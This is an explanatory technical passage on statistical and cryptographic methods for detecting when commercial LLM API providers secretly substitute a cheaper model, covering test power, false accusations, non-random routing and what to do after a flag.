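IRIS's power averages 85% at π = 30%, but it almost always catches some pairs and often misses others. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that it reached 95% power for 64% of the 218 pairs at π = 30%, 31% at π = 20%, and only 1% at π = 10%. These pairs had already passed a check that the substitute produces clearly more tells than the named model. If IRIS caught none of the 54 pairs that failed the check, its average power over all 272 would be 68% at π = 30% and 24% at π = 10%.

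Power also depended on how many responses the researchers had stored. When they halved the collection, average power at π = 30% fell from 85% to 66%. They traced the drop to the smaller collection, not to how they had selected the pairs.

A few live audits agreed with the simulations. The researchers sent 80 requests at a time through OpenRouter and mixed in a substitute themselves at π = 30%. IRIS passed an honest stream from GPT-4o-mini and flagged all three mixtures whose substitute was in its library. A fourth mixture contained Qwen-2.5-72B, which was not in the library. Its result was borderline at 80 requests and clearer at 240, with a p-value of 0.1%. In the simulations, however, IRIS had no power to detect GPT-4o-mini answering 30% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

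API-TAIL's results depend just as much on the substitute, and also on response length. The table shows its power when the substitute is the previous release of Qwen, a cheaper relative of Gemma, or an unrelated model.

| Named model and responses | Substitute | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 10%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
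| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 11% | 42% | 78% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

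On long responses, API-TAIL usually caught Qwen3.6-27B when it came from an outside host but almost never when it came from the developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests. On short responses, where the researchers fixed the sampling settings, the two deployments were about equally easy to catch. The long responses used each host's default settings, so these defaults are the likely cause of the difference. API-TAIL counts responses that are too surprising for the named model, and a host that rules out unlikely tokens will produce few of them. If this explanation is right, a dishonest provider could hide a substitute by setting it to avoid unlikely tokens.

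*API-TAIL* filled the genuine share of each mixture with text generated locally under default settings, so the measured power applies to a provider that uses those settings. A provider that also applies a repetition penalty would start closer to the threshold and would probably be easier to catch.

AgentProv looks weak in the first table partly because Wang and colleagues tested closely related models. Even under full substitution, the two models' tool choices differed by less than a twentieth of the typical distance between model families. As π fell, the distance shrank almost exactly as the 1/π² law implies. When GPT-4o-mini was substituted for GPT-4o, the test statistic was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ under full substitution and 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ with no substitution, so the law predicts 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at π = 50%. The measured value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Since the test needed π = 60% to flag this pair, detecting π = 10%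 would take about 36 times as many requests.

### Why RUT looks strong in one study and weak in others

Zhu and colleagues' averages over all substitution rates do not show how RUT performs at low rates. For a rough estimate, suppose that power jumped from 5% to 100% at a single substitution rate π. RUT's average of 64% for 4-bit Llama would then put the jump at π = 38%, and its average of 39% for 4-bit Gemma would put it at π = 64%.

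RUT did best at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. Its average power was between 86% and 90%, which puts the jump at a π of 11% to 15%. This is close to the best RUT can do with 100 requests. Suppose a substitute were so unlike the named model that each of its responses was more surprising than all 100 local responses to the same prompt. At π = 10%, it would add 0.33 to RUT's statistic, on top of about 0.17 from chance. The threshold is 0.46, so RUT would catch even this substitute only about half the time.

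The zeros in *API-TAIL* have another cause, RUT's high threshold. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same decoding settings, so their threshold only had to allow for chance variation. *API-TAIL* set the threshold high enough to pass every configuration on its list, including honest hosts running at a temperature of 1 when the auditor had asked for 0.5. RUT is very sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to pass those hosts also passes 10% substitution. MET has the same weakness. A version closer to MET's original design, with ten responses per prompt, still caught neither of two substitutes at substitution rates up to 25%.

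API-TAIL's own results support this explanation. Removing the step that fits the temperature reduced the test's power at π = 10% to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length.

However, the comparison may understate the power that RUT and MET could achieve. *API-TAIL* classed a host as ordinary only if it followed the requested temperature. An auditor who had confirmed that the host did so could drop the other temperatures from the list for short responses, which would lower the threshold. RUT and MET would probably regain some power, but the penalties and system prompts still on the list would limit it.

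Zhang, Zhang and Qin also found RUT weak in tests on six sizes of Qwen3 at π = 20%. With 32 requests, a mixed endpoint got a more suspicious score than an honest one 63% of the time under RUT and 99.5% under IRIS. But their prompts asked for strings of sixteen zeros and ones, which suits IRIS. At each position, 0 and 1 are presumably the named model's two most likely tokens, so RUT's score mostly reflects how often the less likely one appears and ignores the pattern. They also used only a third of RUT's usual number of requests.

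Auditors can therefore expect roughly the power Zhu and colleagues measured if they know the provider's settings. Otherwise, they have to accept either a high false-positive rate or very little power.

Cai and colleagues also tested MET on a narrow case. They mixed a 70B Llama model with its 8-bit version and ran 100 simulated audits at each substitution rate. An 8-bit copy is among the hardest substitutes to detect, so the result is weak evidence of how MET would perform against a provider that sends 20% of requests to a much weaker model.

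### KBF's two-round test

A relay that picks a model for each request sends all ten questions in a KBF request to the same model, so Fang and colleagues treat the request, not the question, as the unit of evidence in their test for mixed routing.

The auditor keeps the questions that the reference answered consistently during calibration, then asks them in the same groups three more times: once to the reference and twice to the suspect. For each request, this gives three mismatch rates. A suspect round scores 1 if its mismatch rate is higher than the reference's, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. The test statistic adds up the scores over all requests:

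T = Σ [sign(first round − reference) + sign(second round − reference)]

Suppose that on one request the reference and the first round have no mismatches, and the second round has four. This request adds 1 to T. If the relay is honest, each of the three records was equally likely to be the reference's. The score would still be 1 if the reference label went to the other record without mismatches, but it would be −2 if the label went to the record with four. The auditor calculates how T would vary if the label were assigned at random within every request, and flags the relay if the probability of a total at least as high as the observed one is below 5%.

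If all other requests are ties, eight requests like this one are enough for a flag, because (2/3)⁸ is 3.9%. A request with more mismatches than the reference in both rounds is stronger evidence, because only one of the three labellings gives it the full score of 2. Three such requests are enough, because (1/3)³ is 3.7%.

A second round helps because the relay chooses a model again for every request. Suppose each round has 32 requests, the substitute always produces mismatches and the reference never does. The auditor then reaches 95% power when the share of requests sent to the substitute, π, is about 27% with one round or about 19% with two.

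The measured results are similar for the easier pairs. This table shows the lowest π at which the test had 95% power against substitutes of the same class.

| Named model | Substitute | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2 | 34% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2 | 42% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |

For four budget substitutes, the range was 22% to 50% with one round and 15% to 34% with two. Sonnet had only 224 questions, the fewest of the four named models, which probably explains part of its poor result.

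Fang and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying stored answers 10,000 times per pair, changing only which requests went to the substitute. The replays precisely measure the effect of random routing, but not how much the answers would vary if the auditor collected them again.

The two-round test also lacks the safety margin of KBF's ordinary test, because it assumes that an honest relay mismatches exactly as often as the reference. In the earlier example, an honest relay's settings double its mismatch rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. The ordinary test flags that relay about 0.3% of the time. With 32 requests of ten questions each, even the one-round version of the paired test would flag it roughly a quarter of the time. KBF's record of no false accusations under six deployments came from the ordinary test, so it is not evidence that the two-round test is equally safe.

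Caching can also cause false accusations. If an honest relay stores its first-round answers and returns them again in the second round, the audit counts the same chance differences twice. With many requests, this would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12%.

### Estimating the substitution rate

An auditor who knows the substitute can estimate how often the provider uses it. The observed rate of mismatches or tells lies between the named model's rate and the substitute's, and its position between them gives π:

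estimated π = (observed rate − honest rate) / (substitute's rate − honest rate)

Suppose 5% of the named model's responses are tells, 50% of the substitute's are, and 14% of the responses the auditor observes are. The estimated share of responses from the substitute is then (14 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 20%. KBF uses the same formula with mismatch rates, averaged over requests and over both rounds.

A single estimate of π can be very imprecise. With 80 requests, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. Dividing by the 45-point gap between the honest and substitute rates gives a standard error of 8.6 points for π, so the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 37%. If the substitute's tell rate were only 20%, the interval around the same estimate would run from 0% to about 60%. Uncertainty about the honest and substitute rates widens the interval further.

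The estimates were close to the true rates on average. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested the formula on the 268 pairs in which the substitute produces more tells than the named model, again with 80 requests. The mean estimates were 11.0%, 20.4%, 30.3% and 50.1% for true rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true rate 92% to 93% of the time. In the live audits, where π was 30%, the estimates for the three substitutes in the library were 26%, 30% and 43%.

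If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, the formula has two unknowns. The data determine only the product of π and the gap between the two models, so frequent use of a similar model looks the same as occasional use of a very different one. The table shows what this implies for three possible substitutes if the reference mismatches on 2% of KBF's questions and the suspect on 10%.

| Substitute's mismatch rate | Estimated π |
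|---|---|
| 22% | 40% |
| 34% | 25% |
| 52% | 16% |

KBF reports the range from the lowest estimate to the highest, here 16% to 40%. This range is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error, and it is meaningful only if the real substitute is one of the candidates. Fang and colleagues used GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as candidates.

An auditor without a list of candidates can still set a lower bound, because no substitute can mismatch on more than 100% of the questions. In the example, π must be at least 8/98, or about 8%. The auditor can't set an upper bound, because a substitute that mismatches on exactly 10% of the questions could be answering every request.

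IRIS reports the same kind of lower bound for substitutes outside its library. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested this by removing each substitute from the library in turn and retraining the classifier on the remaining models. The average bound was 7% when π was 10%, and 20% when π was 30%. Average detection power at π = 30% fell only slightly, from 85% to 78%. But the bound is estimated from a sample, so in any one audit it may be above the true rate. Even with no substitution, it averaged 2%, because the method rounds negative estimates up to zero. An auditor can get a bound that holds 95% of the time by replacing the observed rate in the formula with its lower confidence limit.

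Auditors may also not realise that the substitute is missing from their library. IRIS checks whether a response looks unlike the output of every model in the library, but this check flagged only 19% of responses from missing substitutes, compared with 4% of responses from the named model. Unless auditors have independent evidence of which model the provider used, the lower bound is safer to report.

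### Routing that is not random

Nearly all of these simulations choose the model for each request at random, with a fixed probability. If a real provider routes by a rule instead, the π that the audit measures may be very different from the one other customers get.

Routing by length is an obvious way to save money, because providers pay for computation by the token. Suppose a customer sends 90 short requests that produce 100 tokens each and 10 long ones that produce 5,000 each. If the provider substitutes only on the long ones, π is 10%, but the substitute writes 85% of the tokens. KBF and IRIS ask for short answers, so they would miss the substitution. A provider that sends easy questions to a cheap model could cause the opposite error. A request for eight random digits looks easy, so the substitute might answer every audit request but only a small part of a customer's harder work.

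Heavy load creates a similar problem even when the provider has no intent to evade an audit. Suppose a quarter of all requests arrive at peak hours, and an overloaded provider sends 40% of peak requests and no off-peak requests to a substitute, so π is 10% overall. If the auditor spread 80 requests in proportion to traffic, IRIS would have an average power of about 30%. If the auditor sent all 80 at peak hours, the power would be between 85% and 96%, the averages at π = 30% and π = 50%. If the auditor sent them all off-peak, any flag would be a false positive.

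An auditor who suspects overload should therefore test at peak times instead of spreading the requests out. Testing many periods and reporting the worst would raise the false-positive rate, so the auditor has to choose the times before seeing any results or use a stricter threshold for each period tested. The resulting estimate of π would apply only to peak hours.

Providers may also change their routing when they suspect an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that uses the genuine model more often when it sees repeated prompts or questions from known benchmarks. MET, AgentProv and IRIS repeat their prompts. KBF's second round, which adds power against random routing, repeats all the questions from the first and so might also alert the provider. RUT and API-TAIL send each prompt only once.

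For open-weight models, API-TAIL could in principle avoid the problem of unrepresentative traffic. It requires only the prompts and the returned text, so customers could score responses they have already received from their normal work. The sample would then reflect whatever rules the provider applied to that customer's account, prompts and times of use. The customer would have to calibrate the threshold on similar prompts, and the result would apply only to that customer.

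## What a flag on a commercial endpoint shows

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which model had answered each request. On a commercial endpoint only the provider knows, so an auditor can count flags but not errors. The table lists five published audits of such endpoints.

| Test | What the auditors compared | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MET, summer 2024 | Commercial Llama endpoints with the weights Meta released | 11 of 31 (35%) |
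| LLMmap, late 2025 | Unofficial resellers' endpoints with stored fingerprints of known models | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| KBF, 2026 | Relays with a fixed host of the same model | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| IRIS, 2026 | Pairs of hosts selling the same open-weight model | 14 of 15 pairs (93%) |
| MET, RUT and AgentProv, 2026 | OpenRouter endpoints with local copies of the weights | 8, 7 and 2 of 9 (89%, 78% and 22%) |

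These percentages depend at least as much on what the test is sensitive to as on what the providers did, so none of them is the share of providers that cheat.

### Real differences with unknown causes

Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and MET flagged 11. If every endpoint had been honest and MET's false-positive rate had been exactly 5%, the average would have been 1.6 flags, and 11 or more would have occurred in about one in 6 million such surveys. Chance alone therefore does not explain the flags, though unusual settings may explain some of them. More worryingly, some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. A customer has reason to avoid such an endpoint even if it runs a badly configured copy of the right weights.

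Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts with each other instead of with a reference. They collected 80 responses to each of two random-string prompts from every host of three open-weight models, then trained a classifier to tell each pair of hosts apart. For each pair they reported the result from whichever prompt worked better, which nearly doubles the chance of a false flag. But the weakest of the 14 flagged pairs had an AUROC of 0.67, almost four standard errors above chance, so the differences are almost certainly real. The classifier perfectly separated two hosts that both advertised 8-bit weights for Mistral-Nemo, and it distinguished Mistral's own endpoint from all three of the other hosts. An auditor who treated every detectable difference as substitution would therefore accuse nearly every host.

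Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the same nine endpoints, and no endpoint passed all three. MET and RUT rejected the same six endpoints, but AgentProv cleared four of them. The researchers suggest that hidden system prompts, which affect text more than tool choice, explain much of the disagreement. Their token counts only weakly support this, because MET rejected all five endpoints with surplus prompt tokens but also three of the four without. The Mistral-Nemo endpoint is the best candidate for further investigation because it failed all three tests and showed no sign of a hidden prompt.

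AgentProv also accepted all nine OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues accessed through OpenRouter and compared with OpenAI's own API. This is reassuring, but nine passes are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 28%, and nobody outside OpenRouter can confirm that the requests reached the genuine models.

### What KBF's flags have in common

Fang and colleagues report the most informative pattern of flags. Six of their seven flags were on Claude models, and none were on the 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. When they extended the audit to eleven platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, including seven of the ten that sold Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the survey.

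The flags differ greatly in strength. On one platform, the mismatch rates were 48% for Opus and 44% for Sonnet, as expected if another model answered every request. On another, they were 20% and 13%, which could come from mixed routing or from a close relative of the named model. Fang and colleagues measured these four endpoints in three separate rounds and the rest only once.

Two more Opus endpoints had mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, close to KBF's flagging threshold of roughly 8%. These rates are easier to explain without substitution. Sonnet's mismatch rate rose from 1.3% to about 5% when Fang and colleagues sent its questions through a coding agent with long built-in instructions. A relay that resells access through such an agent could plausibly cause a similar rise for Opus, whose normal rate is 4.3%.

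Seven platforms sold both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in a cheap tier and a more expensive one. KBF flagged the cheap tier on five platforms for Opus and two for Sonnet, and the expensive tier on one platform for each model. Average mismatch rates were about 16% in the cheap tiers and between 5% and 8% in the expensive ones. Because the platform and the advertised model are the same in both tiers, a poor reference cannot easily explain the difference, but the comparison does not show what the cheap tiers were serving.

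Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints. But the endpoints involved different models and resellers, and with so few of them the study could have missed a substantial effect.

### Correcting a flag rate for errors

If an auditor knows a test's error rates, they can estimate how many endpoints really substitute. Let b be the fraction that substitute, as before. Flags come from substituting endpoints that the test catches and honest ones that it wrongly accuses:

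share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Solving for b gives

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints in their audit, or 45.8%. The table shows what that share implies under three sets of published error rates for LLMmap. It is only an illustration, because the second and third rows use rates from Fang and colleagues, who set up LLMmap differently.

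| Source of the error rates | FPR | TPR | Estimated share that substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reseller study's own test bed | 3% | 95% | 47% |
| FPR from 16 same-reference trials, TPR from the six-deployment experiment | 31% | 77% | 32% |
| Both from the six-deployment experiment | 63% | 77% | below zero |

A negative estimate means that the test flagged fewer endpoints than it would have if all of them had been honest. The rates in the last row therefore cannot describe this audit, unless the test happened to flag unusually few of the 24 endpoints by chance. The correction is also fragile when a test barely separates honest endpoints from dishonest ones. In the plainest of the six deployments, LLMmap flagged 60% of both, so the formula divides by zero.

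The study's rates are probably too favourable. The test bed had only three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones, so its 3% FPR is weak evidence about other models or relays with hidden prompts. The three substitutions also copied patterns that the researchers had already found with LLMmap. In a better check, the researchers queried the official APIs, and LLMmap correctly identified all eight models. Eight correct results would occur 5% of the time if the FPR were 31%, and about 0.03% of the time if it were 63%. But the stored fingerprints presumably came from the official APIs, so this check does not cover a reseller's different settings either.

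Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Even if the error rates in the first row were known exactly, 24 independent endpoints would leave a 95% interval from about 25% to 70%. These 24 came from three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not extend the result to the other 14 services they identified.

### The evidence behind the 11 failures

Four of the 11 failing endpoints matched a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A reseller would rarely save money that way, so some of these are probably fingerprint errors. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat, the version that does not reason before answering, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched a particular release of DeepSeek-V3. Only four matched a small model from another developer.

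Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also compared each endpoint's output distribution, accuracy and response times with those of the official API. Nine of the 11 failing endpoints had problems on at least two of these measures, compared with four of the 13 that passed. This makes it likely that most of the 11 differed from the official service.

For some endpoints, the different pieces of evidence agree. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the endpoint's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, fell sharply. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, and it scored 3.3%, against 14.4% for the official GPT-4o-mini. At another reseller, DeepSeek-Reasoner's AIME accuracy was 39 percentage points below the official API's, as one might expect if the model answered without reasoning first.

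The study's most striking example is much weaker. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. But GLM-4-9B was only the nearest fingerprint in the library, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while all eight official endpoints were within 20.0 of their own fingerprints. More importantly, the resellers' accuracy on the AIME was only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B would almost certainly have done far worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard benchmarks, but they make that argument about easier tests, and in their own results a gap appears on the AIME. It seems more likely that the fingerprint match was wrong, or that the resellers used a different model only for some requests.

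Zhang, Jiang and colleagues described the matches as evidence consistent with substitution and added that fingerprints do not prove which model is running. But Wang and colleagues cite the study as "documenting wholesale backbone swaps such as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B".

A pass can also be misleading, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed the fingerprint check at one of the same resellers, but its AIME accuracy there was 40 points lower than the official API's.

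### Testing many endpoints

An auditor who tests 28 honest endpoints at a true FPR of 5% should expect 1.4 false flags, and has a 76% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Auditors can limit that chance by using a stricter rule for flagging endpoints that accounts for the whole set of results.

Holm's method keeps the chance of flagging one or more honest endpoints to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/28, the next with 5%/27, and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the auditor stops and flags only the endpoints before it.

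The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 5%/28, the second smallest with 2 × 5%/28, and so on, then flags every endpoint up to the last one that passes. Its standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in a particular way.

KBF flagged seven of its 28 results, and five of those flags have p-values below one in a million. The p-values for the two borderline Opus endpoints are about 0.6% and 3.7% if all 681 answers were usable.

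| Rule | Limit for the endpoint at 0.6% | Limit for the endpoint at 3.7% | Flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 5% | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.07% | 1.25% | 6 |
| Holm | 0.22% | not reached | 5 |

Holm's method suits an auditor who plans to name providers, because each false accusation does separate harm. An auditor deciding which endpoints to investigate further can use Benjamini–Hochberg and accept that a few leads will be false.

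Neither correction helps with false flags caused by settings. KBF's safety margin already makes chance an unlikely explanation for the borderline results. If an honest endpoint's true mismatch rate were exactly the 4.3% measured for the reference, its observed rate would reach 8.2% only a few times in a million. If a relay's settings raised its true rate to 8%, its observed rate would reach 8.2% about half the time, and adjusting the p-values would not reveal the cause.

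### Testing every month

If the auditor checks the 28 honest endpoints every month at a 5% FPR, there will be 16.8 false flags a year on average. If errors are independent, each endpoint has a 46% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in that year.

A sequential test avoids this by carrying a running score from month to month, as the audit of token billing does from response to response.

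Suppose, as in the invented audit, that an honest endpoint departs from the recorded answers on 5% of questions and an endpoint with mixed routing departs on 8%. The auditor starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 8/5 after each departure and by 92/95 after each match, and flags the endpoint if the score ever reaches 1/α, or 20. For an honest endpoint the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.05 × 8/5 + 0.95 × 92/95 = 1

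If an endpoint serves the advertised model, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the audits continue for years. For the endpoint with mixed routing, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 370 questions on average, or four monthly audits of 100. To keep the chance of any false flag among 28 endpoints below 5%, the auditor can raise the threshold to 20 × 28, or 560. Detection then takes about 780 questions.

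This guarantee also depends on the honest rate being right. If the reference changes and honest relays start to depart on 8% of questions, the test will eventually flag all of them.

### When misrouting is an accident

A confirmed difference may still have an innocent explanation, even if requests went to the wrong place. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem reports that a routing error in August sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

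The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two auditors could therefore have tested the same service on the same day and correctly reached opposite verdicts. An auditor who spread requests over many accounts would have struggled to detect the fault in its early weeks. Even if half of the misrouted responses had been tells and honest responses had almost never been, the auditor would have needed about 750 requests for a 95% chance of detection at π = 0.8%.

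Evidence about intent has to come from sources other than the responses, such as the provider's logs, its contracts with suppliers, or how it reacts when someone points out the problem.

### What to do after a flag

Before making a flag public, an auditor should work through these steps in order:

1. **Retest with fresh questions.** The auditor should retest the reference at the same time, in case it has changed. New questions also guard against a set that happened to suit the named model badly. They are cheap: Fang and colleagues generated 724 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 for $2.06. The auditor should decide beforehand how many retests to run and what result will count as confirmation.

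2. **Check token counts and documented settings.** Wang and colleagues' token check takes only 12 short requests per endpoint. Besides hidden prompts, it can reveal that several deployments share the endpoint, because the count may then change between identical calls. The check requires the model's tokenizer and chat template, which they could obtain and verify for only 84 of OpenRouter's 358 endpoints. The auditor should also match the reference to any settings the provider documents.

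3. **Use a different kind of test.** Because hidden prompts affect both MET and RUT, a rejection by both is not much stronger than a rejection by one. Tool choices, factual answers or benchmark accuracy would add more. The auditor should choose the second test by asking which innocent explanation is still plausible.

4. **Ask the provider.** Useful questions concern the model version, precision, hidden instructions, fallback models and any incidents on the dates of the audit. The auditor should finish collecting data first. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

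5. **Report a difference, not a motive.** The report should give the endpoint, dates, price tier, requested settings, size of the difference and p-value. It should also say how many endpoints the auditor tested, including those that passed, and what false-positive rate the test has had on honest endpoints. Publishing the raw responses lets the provider and other researchers check the result.

An auditor can defend the claim "On these dates, answers sold as model X differed from the developer's API on 20% of questions, against 4% when we retested the API itself," but not the claim "This company sells a fake X." Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one advertised, and explain that the term does not imply intent. Most readers will assume it does, so "inconsistent with the advertised model" would be a better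 phrase.

### Checks that need the provider's cooperation

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can offer better evidence than text. Cai and colleagues, for example, evaluated trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The hardware computes a short code from the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the code with a key that traces to the manufacturer. A customer can compare the code with the one for the published model.

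Two different sets of weights will practically never produce the same code, so this check has no error rates like those of a statistical test. But a harmless software update also changes the code, so a customer who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse an honest provider. A dishonest provider could show customers one protected server and send their requests to another, unless each response carries proof of which server produced it. The method also relies on the hardware being secure.

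Cryptographic proofs avoid that reliance but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token response would take more than 18 days.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, is much cheaper because it removes most of the randomness from the comparison. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the provider and the auditor start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. The auditor runs the provider's response through a trusted copy of the model and computes, for each token,

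divergence = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider returned)

Suppose the totals are 2.4 for "blue" and 2.1 for "red". The divergence is 0 if the provider returned "blue" and 0.3 if it returned "red". A divergence of 0.3 might come from a rounding difference between two kinds of processor, but a divergence of 5 would be much harder to explain. The auditor averages the divergence over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest deployments produce.

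More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest use. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. An AUROC that high guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at a 1% FPR and 98% at a 5% FPR. It does not guarantee any minimum TPR at a 0.1% FPR, a rate that an auditor of many providers might want.

The false-positive rate again depends on which honest deployments the auditor used for calibration. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed two types of processor for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the range of honest results widened. The test still caught large changes but had difficulty detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

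A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with the same AUROC. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations along with the text, and the auditor checks it against a trusted copy of the model. However, the provider could write the answer with any model, run the finished text through the genuine one, and send the valid record from that run. Token-DiFR mostly closes this loophole.

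Token-DiFR can check ordinary responses afterwards, so a provider that agrees to use shared seeds cannot pass by serving the genuine model only on obvious test questions. For open-weight models, it can also work without the provider's help at temperature 0, where there is no random noise to share. Karvonen and colleagues checked several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. The auditor must still know the exact prompt the model received, so a hidden system prompt could cause a false accusation here too.

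For closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, these checks need the developer's help, so a relay's cooperation is not enough. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose that developers offer a simple service that outsiders could use to verify a model's identity. Some resellers have put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. Such a badge is only the seller's claim unless it comes with a published method and a named, independent tester.
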